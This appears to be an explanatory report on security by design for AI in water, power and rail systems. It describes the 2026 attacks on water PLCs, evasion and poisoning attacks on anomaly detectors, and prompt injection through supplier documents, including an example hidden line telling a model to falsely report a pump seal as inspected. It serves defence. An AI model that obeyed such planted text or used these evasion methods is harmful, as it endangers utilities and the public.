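# Security by design for AI in critical infrastructure: failsafes, encryption and automated response

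## What does AI do in power, water and transport systems, and why are they hard to secure?

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, power grid breakers and railway signals. Operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch machinery and networks, to advise staff and, in some places, to act on suspected attacks. Security by design means building protection into a system's architecture and default settings from the start. For AI in critical infrastructure, the aim is to keep water safe and power on even when a model is wrong or under an attacker's influence.

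### One loop in a water plant

The water in a town's storage tank has to stay between two levels, because pressure in the pipes drops if it runs low and the tank overflows if it runs high. A sensor at the bottom measures the pressure of the water above it and turns the reading into an electrical signal. A wire carries the signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that usually sits in a metal cabinet nearby. Many times a second, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. It opens the inlet valve when the water falls below the lower level and closes it when the water reaches the upper one. Engineers often write such programs in ladder logic, a graphical language that imitates the wiring diagrams of old electrical relays.

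This loop runs without a person or a network that reaches beyond the cabinet. Operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to watch and control many sites from one place. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024), they view the SCADA system through a human-machine interface, and the system connects to the PLCs. The interface is a screen showing tanks, pumps and alarms, from which an operator can raise the target level or start a pump by hand.

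A water tower may stand miles from the office, so many small utilities link the two by mobile phone network. In one city, PLCs on a cellular network tracked water level, pressure, pump operations and equipment alarms (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If operators lose the SCADA screen, they can no longer see the tank, but the PLC keeps filling it. They may have to drive out and turn the valve themselves if they lose the PLC.

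### The Purdue levels

Engineers classify this equipment with the Purdue Model, which groups devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level. The table lists these examples and shows where each level would sit in the water plant.

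| Level | Equipment | In the water plant | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Readings supply training data for models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC in the cabinet | A small pre-trained model on the controller flags odd readings or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | The control room display | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
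| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) | Years of pump records | A model predicts which pump will need maintenance, or recommends a setting |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Planning, billing, email | A language model helps with engineering workflow; other models search IT and OT data together for threats |

Predictive machine learning, which estimates a number or a category from past data, is typical of levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models, which produce text in answer to a request, are typically kept at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This separation is sensible because developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same request can produce different answers. That variation would be a defect in the logic that opens a valve, though it is at worst a nuisance in a draft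 maintenance plan.

### Four roles, from watching to acting

A model's level is only its address. What its output can cause matters more, and here four roles need separating.

The most modest use of AI in these systems is detection. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements or network traffic depart from it. For example, if a water tank empties faster than on any earlier night, the detector raises an alarm, and a person has to work out whether the cause is a burst main, a failing sensor or an intruder. An advisory model goes further and recommends an action, such as filling the tank before the morning peak or replacing a pump bearing, though the operator can still ignore the recommendation.

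When a model is used for control, its output goes straight to the equipment, with no person in between, and changes a valve position or a target level. The fourth role is responding to threats. In an automated response, software takes an action such as blocking, isolating, resetting or shutting down without waiting for a person's approval. Unlike a controlling model, which routinely adjusts the process throughout the day, a responding model may do nothing for months and then disconnect something important because of a suspected threat.

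AI is mostly used today to detect problems and advise operators, while direct control and autonomous defence look rare. CISA and its partners write that machine learning and statistical modelling have served infrastructure engineering for many years, and their examples at levels 2 and 3 nearly all end with an alert or a recommendation to an operator. They describe learned models inside the control layer only at level 1, where "some modern PLCs" run lightweight models for narrow tasks. They briefly mention autonomous defence among the functions of the business networks, well above the physical equipment. The evidence for this ranking is limited, because the agencies list "established and potential" applications together and do not count the plants that use them. The ranking rests on where they place each use and how they hedge it.

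Any such percentage also depends on how AI is defined. The same guidance classes ladder logic, and some safety instrumented systems (separate equipment whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state), as AI that does not learn. By that definition, the tank loop above has been "AI in control" for decades. These industries have long used systems that act without a person, but letting a learned model choose the action is new.

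### Why office security does not carry over

ODNI's *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), a briefing from the office that coordinates US intelligence, distinguishes industrial control systems, which automate or remotely control physical processes, from IT, which manipulates, records and conveys data. Most of the difficulty in securing power, water and transport systems follows from this difference.

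A programmable logic controller (PLC) may run for twenty years or more, compared with perhaps four or five for an office laptop. The laptop can also restart overnight, while a waterworks has to run around the clock. To install a software patch, staff have to take equipment out of service or run it by hand, then test that everything still works. The patch therefore waits for the next planned shutdown, which may be months away. Eventually the manufacturer stops supporting the model and issues no more patches. Attackers routinely target such devices for this reason, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued jointly with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

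These systems also have strict timing requirements. A protective relay in a substation has a few hundredths of a second to detect a short circuit and open a breaker. A one-second pause for a virus scan, merely irritating on a laptop, could destroy a transformer if it happened in a relay. Security software that works well in an office can therefore be a hazard here, and engineers are right to be suspicious of it.

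Security priorities are also different in these systems. A bank would often rather take a service offline than leak its customers' records, but a waterworks puts availability first because a stopped pump does much more damage than a stranger learning the level of the tank. Leaked data can still be harmful, and CISA warns that a central store of operating data would help an attacker plan something more precise. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) reports the same ordering in joint advice from US, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. Isolation means disconnecting vital OT from all other networks while the service keeps running, and the agencies treat continued service as its purpose. Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens, quoted in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July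 Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), says designers built these systems for reliability and availability and never had cybersecurity in mind.

Failures in these systems can also cause physical harm, so the field distinguishes safety from security. Safety is freedom from physical harm caused by the process, and security is protection of systems and data against interference. Improving one usually helps the other, but they can conflict. For example, locking a control screen after three wrong passwords improves security, but it is dangerous if the operator being locked out has one minute to prevent an overflow.

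Often no one is clearly responsible for the equipment, which may matter as much as any of these problems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) cites a government audit in which only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. The list was due in September 2024. The facilities team is responsible for the chillers and power systems, the information office is responsible for the network, and neither is clearly responsible for security. The audit covered federal agencies, not utilities, but a small-town waterworks with no security staff is unlikely to keep better records.

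### What "stop" means

Much security software responds to problems by stopping a program, a connection or a machine. In operational technology (OT), the consequences of stopping depend on the physical process being controlled.

Trains are the easy case because a standing train rarely hurts anyone. Railway engineers therefore design signals to show red and brakes to clamp on when power or air pressure fails. Standing still is the train's safe state, a condition of the physical process in which it does no harm. There are exceptions, such as when a tunnel fills with smoke, but the rule is good enough to design around.

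When a water pumping station stops, the water tower keeps supplying the town until it drains and the pressure falls. The FBI warns that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, at which point a utility may have to tell its customers to boil their water. At a sewage station, wastewater keeps flowing in after the pumps stop and eventually backs up, so the pumps can safely stay off only while the tank has room.

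Shutting down a whole power grid is not a useful failsafe, because it causes a blackout that is slow to reverse. Many power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Smaller disconnections also carry risk, since generators must produce almost exactly what customers draw at every moment. A faulty line should disconnect, but its current then shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. An automated shutdown would delay trains on a railway and use up a few hours of stored water at a waterworks, but on a grid it could cause the blackout the attacker wanted.

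### The attacks on US water systems in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a "coordinated cyberattack" hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state's IT agency (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). Other states soon reported attacks on their water systems. The FBI had counted at least seven affected states by 30 July, and ABC News reported at least twelve on 4 August (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026).

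The intruders used a crude method. They reached PLCs over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. The FBI describes the attackers as "turning on" the passwords, which suggests that some owners had left password protection off. At least one organisation also found altered control programs after its staff noticed that the ladder logic differed across several sites. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports from CISA's August guidance that in some cases the intruders disabled alarms and shutdown functions, which created unsafe conditions without alerting the operators.

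Three weaknesses made this possible. Many controllers connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall, so anyone on the internet could reach them. Many still had the factory password or had no password. And as Greig reports, utilities had not segmented the controllers from the rest of the network, so no internal barrier separated them from computers used for other purposes. Good security habits in the office did not guarantee protection. In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) noted that the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes, and that vendors or contractors may have installed unrecorded modems that routine scans miss. Contractors also tend to repeat one network design for every customer, so an attack that works on one town may work on the next.

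Specialists already knew of these risks. In November 2023, attackers had exploited a default password on a pumping-station controller in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. In April 2026, the EPA, FBI, CISA and NSA warned of an ongoing threat to water systems from Iranian-affiliated actors (EPA, 2026), and TechRadar reports that CISA updated its warning about exposed controllers four days before the Minnesota attacks. The same article suggests that little was done because tens of thousands of American water systems serve small populations and cannot afford security staff.

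The two federal alerts of 30 July do not mention any use of AI by attackers or defenders. Dana Simberkoff of the software firm AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed devices and work faster, "but the vulnerabilities were already there."

Counts of the victims differ. CISA reported in August that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July. Greig, writing in October about a white paper by an industry coalition that wants binding federal rules, puts the number at hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Both counts could be right, since CISA's covers only one month, but CISA's is better sourced. Either count is well under one percent of the 152,000 public water systems reported in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

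Official accounts of the damage differ. SecureWorld relays CISA's statement that the attacks had caused no significant disruption, and describes them as largely attempts to explore and gain access. Yet CISA's July alert reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, and the FBI recorded loss of pressure and flooding. Both accounts are probably true at different scales, since no region lost its water but some towns had their service disrupted. According to the FBI, the severity depended on whether the affected PLC was used for monitoring or control, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

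Suspicion immediately fell on Iran, which had been at war with the United States since 28 February, but the government was slower to assign blame than it had been in the spring. The FBI alert refers only to "malicious cyber actors", and Paganini wrote that officials had still not made a formal attribution by late August. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the choice of PLCs typical of CyberAv3ngers, a group that government and private experts link to Iran, but it still includes the caveat "if these attacks are indeed Iran's doing".

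Later reporting has been less cautious. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, treats the group as responsible for the earlier attacks on US water utilities and describes a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The source is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 says the group has moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging the computers that run safety processes.

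## How can the AI itself be deceived, corrupted or simply go wrong?

The July intruders targeted controllers, passwords and cellular modems. A utility that installs an anomaly detector to catch the next intrusion also gives attackers a new target, and the detector can get worse even if no one alters it.

### How an anomaly detector works

Most of these detectors learn only from recordings of normal operation, because real attacks are rare and operators are unwilling to stage them on a working plant. The model produces an estimate, x̂, of the sensor readings, x. Some models predict the next readings from the last few. Others, called autoencoders, compress the readings into a short summary and rebuild them from it. The software computes an error such as ‖x − x̂‖, the distance between the two, and raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. A model trained on normal operation reproduces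 normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests that something has changed.

For example, a water tank might have three sensors, for level, inflow and outflow. Its floor covers 60 square metres, so a surplus of one litre per second raises the water by one millimetre per minute. At ten o'clock the level is 3,000 mm, the inflow is 30 litres per second and the outflow is 20. The model predicts x̂ = (3,010, 30, 20) for one minute later, and the sensors then report x = (3,012, 30, 21). To make the differences comparable, the software divides each one by that sensor's usual noise, say 2 mm for the level and 1 litre per second for the flows. The scaled differences are 1, 0 and 1, which gives an error of √2, or about 1.4. This is below the threshold of 4, so the alarm stays off. If an intruder makes the level sensor report 2,950 mm instead, the error rises to about 30 and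 the alarm sounds.

Engineers choose the threshold from normal data. In one common design, only one normal training reading in 200 exceeds the threshold, and the alarm sounds only if the average error stays high over a short window. A lower threshold would catch subtler attacks but also cause more false alarms.

### False readings that look normal

Any threshold lets an attacker falsify readings slightly without being detected. Suppose the water in the tank is rising by 10 mm per minute, but the falsified sensor reports a rise of 5 mm. The scaled error each minute is 2.5, below the threshold. After an hour, the screen shows the water level 300 mm lower than it is. A check over the whole hour would expose this, since the flow meter readings imply a rise of 600 mm and the level sensor shows only 300 mm. An attacker who also controlled the flow meters could make their readings match the level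 sensor's.

For this kind of attack, called evasion, the attacker must be able to change readings between the sensor and the detector. An intruder who takes over a PLC, as the July intruders did, can in principle falsify whatever that PLC reports. How well the deception works depends on how many sensors the attacker controls and how much they know about the detector.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured how well two kinds of attacker could hide from an anomaly detector. The detector used data from 82 sensors in WADI, a small working water distribution network at a Singapore university. Its recall, the share of attack moments it flagged, was 0.68 when the attacker disguised nothing. Recall fell to 0.12 when the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked but could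 falsify only the sensors attached to one programmable logic controller (PLC). It fell to 0.36 when the attacker could read all the sensor traffic but knew nothing of the detector's internals.

Cruder deception was much less effective. On a simulated network with 43 sensors, replaying old recordings hid an attack only if the attacker controlled at least 40 sensors. With fewer, the detector caught more than it had without the replay, because the replayed values contradicted the live ones. Comparing sensors with one another therefore hinders a clumsy attacker but does little to stop an informed one.

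More recent detectors can still be deceived. On a testbed with a Siemens PLC, the attacks in *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) cut the recall of neural detectors by 17 to 28 percent when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29 to 69 percent with partial knowledge and by up to 99.95 percent with full knowledge.

Laboratory scores may overstate how well detectors work, even when no one is trying to fool them. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test facility, allowing each a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Blakely graded the artificial disturbances by what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only the usual range of each reading stays within it, so the disturbance is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. One who understands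 the physics can push readings further without crossing the limits that trigger a simple alarm.

The older statistical detectors scored perfectly on six of seven disturbances in the simulator against the attacker who understood the physics. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant, where the neural detectors scored lowest. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a utility can use a simulator to help choose a detector but not to predict how often it will work. Blakely did not tune the disturbances to beat any particular detector, and an attacker who did would probably go undetected more often.

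A detector can miss false readings that still satisfy the relationship it checks. If the tank's detector tests only whether the level changes by inflow minus outflow, an attacker can add 5 litres per second to both flow readings without changing the detector's error. A second model that uses the outflow reading to forecast the town's demand would then produce a forecast that is 25 percent too high.

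Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a score in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*. If an attacker makes a small change b to the readings they control, the detector's errors change by Jb, where J is a matrix of sensitivities, and the second model's output changes by u·b. The score Γ is the smallest size of Jb, scaled for noise, among all changes for which u·b = 1. It measures the least evidence an attacker has to reveal per unit of harm, which is zero in the tank example.

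On a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, the simplified detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, but Γ was zero for 64.7% of the audited combinations of channels and downstream tasks. Γ describes only very small changes, so this does not mean that 64.7% of attacks would succeed. A version of the detector that monitored all 85 features had no exact blind spots. Γ is still useful for deciding what to inspect, because the ten combinations with the lowest Γ typically included four where a full attack worked, compared with none in ten chosen at random.

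One proposed defence is to train detectors on disguised attacks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, using recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore. These recordings are the field's standard benchmark. They reported 95% accuracy on attack data that they had not used directly in training, but about 88% of the test readings were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%. They had also generated the disguised training attacks from the same recordings that they tested on, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch a new kind of attack.

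Noise also limits which attacks a detector can catch, however well it is trained. Three of the 15 attacks recorded on WADI change readings by less than the normal process noise. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives this as one reason its detector did worse on WADI than on SWaT.

### Checks from physics and separate sensors

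Falsified sensor readings can be detected when they contradict physical laws. Conservation of mass requires that a tank's floor area times the rate at which its water level changes (A·dL/dt) equal total inflow minus total outflow. A running pump should also pass roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump none. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, extracted both kinds of rule automatically from normal recordings, with a tolerance for noise. In one recorded attack on SWaT, the level reading fell by a millimetre per second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which immediately violated the conservation rule.

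Five such rules caught 12 of the 35 attacks on SWaT, and nine rules caught 20. Nijsse and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which physical rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The rules miss attacks on parts of the plant that have no meters, and changes small enough to pass for noise. They also suit some processes much better than others. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the method found no pump rules and only three weak balances. Physical checks are well worth having because an operator can understand exactly which law a reading has broken, but they are not a complete defence.

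They also fail if the attacker controls every meter in the equation, so at least one sensor should be out of the attacker's reach. A second sensor of the same make in the same cabinet does not achieve this. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that redundant sensors usually share a location and protection, and often a supplier, so they guard against faults but not against a deliberate attack. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. At the tank, an operator could look at a gauge on the wall.

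Some evidence from farming suggests that one or two well-placed checks can remove most or all of a detector's harmful blind spots. Chebolu and colleagues tested a detector on crop data from five sources and found six such blind spots among the 31 possible combinations of sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced these to two, and adding a check on acreage removed the rest.

At least one organisation found altered controller programs in July, and detecting these requires a different comparison. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav et al., 2025) recovers a formula linking a PLC's inputs to its outputs and flags any later departure from it. The method does not need the PLC's source code, which vendors and operators often keep secret, and it gives staff a readable rule to explain each alarm. But it assumes that the sensor readings are genuine, so it has to work alongside the checks above.

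### Poisoned training data

An attacker can change what a detector learns as normal instead of hiding from it. Many detectors retrain periodically on fresh plant data, so someone who controls a sensor for long enough can shift its readings a little at a time until a value that would once have set off the alarm no longer does. For example, the attacker could make a full tank look almost empty so that the pumps keep filling it until it overflows. If the detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, each false reading has to get past the current version first, which makes the attack slow.

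Early studies disagreed about whether poisoning a detector's training data works. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues showed that poisoning can work on both synthetic and real industrial data, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

Poisoning can also happen in the archive, when an attacker edits stored records or a clerk mislabels an export so that attack data is labelled "normal". *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of poisoning on 11 detectors using SWaT, adding contamination equal to 1–10% of the clean training data. The attacker was assumed to know the general design of the system but could alter only the training data. The table shows results for five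 of the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds a sequence of readings with a neural network | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to similar past readings | 0.848 | 0.648 |
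| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal readings | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Tests whether readings vary together as usual | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Tests how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell from 0.881 to 0.440 when only 1% of its training data was contaminated. Detectors that rely on close resemblance to past examples are especially fragile, because a new attack can match the few attacks already stored in the training data. Methods that summarise the data as a whole are sturdier, but they detect less to begin with. The isolation forest missed about 42% of attack readings even with clean training data. These figures come from one dataset, and Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a utility with a corrupted archive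 might not have. A utility unsure of its records would still do better with one of the sturdier methods, or could run one alongside the autoencoder and investigate when their results differ.

Training a model jointly across utilities gives attackers another way in. In federated learning, several plants train a common detector by exchanging model updates while their readings stay on site, so the coordinator never sees the data behind an update. Nijsse and colleagues simulated ten plants, three of them compromised. Recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 points, but the overall F1 score did not fall, so an operator monitoring only that score would have missed the problem. Requiring each plant's training data to obey the physical rules removed 78% of the damage (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%) without rejecting any honest plant. The requirement does not stop a plant that submits genuine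 data for inspection and then trains on different data.

The main defence is control over the training data. CISA advises operators to know where it is kept and who can view or change it. Before a retrained model goes live, staff can also run it on stored examples of past attacks and compare its results on each one with those of the model it replaces.

### Drift

Drift can happen without an attacker. The model's baseline for normal operation goes out of date when a pump wears, an operator changes a target level, or a new housing estate draws more water.

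In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for five detectors that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded, then applied them to later SWaT recordings. Four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings, so many false alarms that operators would soon ignore them. The fifth, which derives explicit models of the process, flagged 1.3%.

Updating a detector's model of normal behaviour can improve it or make it much worse. Shi and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that a random attack moment looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An update raised one detector's score from 0.450 to 0.785 on the WADI dataset, but another update lowered a different detector's score from 0.887 to 0.518 on SWaT. Across 15 pairings of detector and dataset, the average score was 0.751 without updates, 0.759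 when every detector was updated, and 0.809 when only those with persistently high errors were updated. However, that selective policy relied on complete recordings, which are not available in a live plant. It also transferred poorly to a trial on batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 updates it recommended helped.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) recommends frequent recalibration and retraining, and tracking the false-positive rate as an early sign of drift. This is reasonable advice, but every retraining is another chance for poisoned data to enter. Shi and colleagues tried pausing updates while alarm rates were high, but a long attack could still come to be treated as normal. It seems safer to tie retraining to a known change, such as a new pump, and to have an engineer who knows the plant approve the data.

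### Compromised vendors and updates

Few utilities build their own models. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It also notes that secretive vendors can hide functions that make outside connections or alter engineering work. An attacker who gets into a vendor's development systems, hosting or update channel does not need access to the utility, and one compromised update could reach every customer that installs it.

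Operators can address much of this risk when they buy a product. CISA tells them to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and to find out where its models run. It also says contracts should specify when the operator can switch AI features off, and vendors should warn customers if they discover that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Where possible, the product should work without a permanent link to the vendor.

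These measures help with ordinary software more than with a corrupted model. A list of components does not show what a model has learned, and a valid signature on an update identifies the sender but does not rule out that an intruder had already tampered with it at the source. Testing each update on separate equipment will catch a plainly broken model but may well miss one that misbehaves only in a rare situation the testers never created. CISA gives no figures for how often any of these checks succeed, so the plant needs to tolerate a bad model even after careful purchasing.

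### Instructions hidden in text

Language models have a weakness that sensor models do not. They receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and *Skill-Inject* (2026) explains that they cannot reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text the model will read. OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks it first in its list of threats to language model applications.

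An attacker needs little access to deceive an AI agent. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for such agents, assumes an attacker who cannot alter the model, its standing instructions or its tools, but can plant text in a web page or email that the agent later reads. At a waterworks, a supplier's data sheet might contain a hidden line that tells the model to report a pump seal as recently inspected. An employee who asks the model to summarise the sheet has done nothing wrong and may never see the line.

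*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) argues that industrial documents often feed later technical and operational work, so an injected falsehood can spread beyond one bad answer. A false inspection entry, for example, could lead to a maintenance schedule that leaves a worn seal in service. The paper found no earlier literature directly addressing injection through such documents, so the size of the risk is largely unmeasured.

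Filters that search for suspicious instructions are only partly effective, because attackers can disguise an instruction or split it into pieces. It is more dependable to limit which systems the model's output can affect and to have someone check any consequential claim against the original document or the equipment itself.

### Can a language model be trusted with safety decisions?

A language model can also mislead staff without an attacker. It may hallucinate a plausible but false answer, such as an invented pressure limit, and an operator who believes it could damage equipment or create a hazard. CISA and its partner agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

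The judgement does not cover all machine learning. The same guidance lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks that small predictive models perform on some modern PLCs. Such a model performs a narrow task on a fixed set of inputs, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a system that accepts any text.

The agencies base their conclusion on reasoning about hallucination and reliability, and give no measured error rate for language models on plant tasks. Their guidance dates from December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Fewer hallucinations would weaken part of the argument, but a more accurate model can still follow a planted instruction, and its reasoning may still be hard to audit after an accident. Anyone putting a language model in charge of a safety decision would first need to know how often it fails at that task, including when someone is trying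 to make it fail.

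## How should the AI be connected so that its failure does not reach the plant?

If a utility runs a bad model without knowing it, the damage depends mostly on what the model's output can reach.

### The December 2025 guidance

The main official advice on this problem is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), in collaboration with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

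1. Understand AI, its particular risks and the training that staff will need.
2. Decide whether a proposed use in OT is worthwhile, and manage the data, vendors and integration problems that come with it.
3. Set up governance, and test models before and during use.
4. Build oversight and failsafes into any OT system that contains AI.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge contributions from BP, Australian infrastructure organisations and five technology companies: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. All five sell security products, some of which use AI, so they have a commercial interest in what operators buy. Even so, under the second principle, operators should check whether an established tool would do the job before considering a newer AI product.

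The agencies give the example of a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before choosing a product, it sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also sets conditions, including that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. In its summary, the NSA (2025) advises operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

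### A one-way route out of the plant

Suppose a waterworks has passed that test and wants a model to recommend how full to keep its storage tank. The model needs readings from the plant but doesn't need to send anything to the PLC, so the connection can be one-way.

The PLC and the SCADA software run as before, and the historian stores their readings. Every minute, a server next to the historian sends out a copy of the relevant readings. CISA calls this a push-based architecture, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the OT network. CISA also suggests sending only the values or summaries the model needs, which leaves less data to steal. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, applies the same push rule to every OT connection.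 If the OT side always starts the connection, its firewall never has to accept one from outside.

The copy leaves through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the other, joined by an optical fibre. The far side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, whatever software runs there. Ordinary network connections rely on replies to confirm delivery, so software on the plant side has to imitate those replies. The sender often numbers or repeats its messages so that the receiver can spot gaps.

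The copy arrives at a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the office. The model's account can read this second historian and do nothing else. If the model recommends lowering the tank's minimum level from 3.0 to 2.6 metres overnight to save electricity, the recommendation appears as text on a screen.

An engineer checks the advice and puts it through the plant's normal process for approving changes. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes a thorough version, in which reviewers consider the engineering, safety, physical limits, operations and maintenance before a manager approves. Staff back up the whole system immediately before and after the change. Fully reviewing every overnight adjustment would be impractical, so the waterworks might approve a range of levels once, say 2.6 to 3.4 metres, and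 let the operator on duty accept any advice within it. The operator then types the new level into the SCADA system.

A utility that cannot afford a diode can send the data through a firewall to an audited staging buffer, a server that holds each transfer and logs who collects it. This is cheaper and often good enough, but the one-way rule then depends on software settings that someone can misconfigure or an intruder can change.

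A diode only enforces the direction of data flow, and does not check whether the readings are true or protect them after they leave. NCSC also warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions with ordinary software managing the traffic between them, because this restores the two-way connection that the first diode removed.

### An intruder in control of the model

Suppose an intruder gains complete control of the model, perhaps through a corrupted update. The table shows the same route for the read-only model and for one that can send commands to the PLC.

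| Step | Read-only model behind a diode | Model that can write to the PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Data leave the plant | The intruder sees the readings the plant sends, but cannot ask for more or reach the sender | The intruder can also use the return path to query the PLC |
| The model produces an output | The intruder can invent advice or hide a real fault | The intruder can do the same and can also compose commands |
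| The output arrives | Staff see text on a screen | The PLC receives a command |
| Someone or something checks it | The operator or a reviewer can reject it | Only limits outside the model can block it |
| The process responds | The valve moves only if a person acts | The valve can move at once, and the intruder can try again |

With the read-only model, the intruder has to persuade someone to act on its advice. Advice to empty the tank would fail, but advice to lower the minimum water level by 0.4 metres, to 2.6 metres, looks reasonable. The tank's floor covers 60 square metres, so this would cut the reserve by 24,000 litres. At an outflow of 20 litres per second, the town would have 20 minutes less water if the pumps failed. The loss is real but small, because the approved range does not allow a larger one.

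A model that fails to warn of a fault may be more dangerous than one that gives bad advice. If a waterworks has stopped inspecting its pumps because a model predicts their failures, an intruder who suppresses the model's warnings can hide a failing bearing until the pump breaks. The plant should therefore keep its existing alarms and inspections alongside the model, at least until it has other ways to detect the same faults.

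A diode also does not stop files that people carry past it. If the model produces a pump schedule and an engineer takes it into the plant on a USB stick, the intruder has a route back in. Typing in one number by hand is slower, but a person can see exactly what enters the system. Where files have to cross, CISA's zero trust guide recommends verifying their cryptographic signatures and restricting who may use removable media. A signature would not help if the compromised model's own server had signed the file.

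### When the model can write to controllers

A model with write access gives the intruder control over the physical process. If the intruder shut the inlet valve, a tank holding 3 metres of water would run dry in two and a half hours at the same outflow. If the intruder held the valve open and water flowed in 10 litres per second faster than it left, the level would rise by a metre in 100 minutes and the tank might overflow. Staff could intervene in that time if they noticed, but an intruder with broad access to the PLC might also falsify the level on their screen.

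Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* describes existing software that sits between an AI agent and a PLC and translates the agent's requests into the PLC's own commands. The PLC keeps its safety interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions, and checks values before acting on them. This is much better than letting the agent contact the PLC directly, but it makes the translating software a valuable target for attackers.

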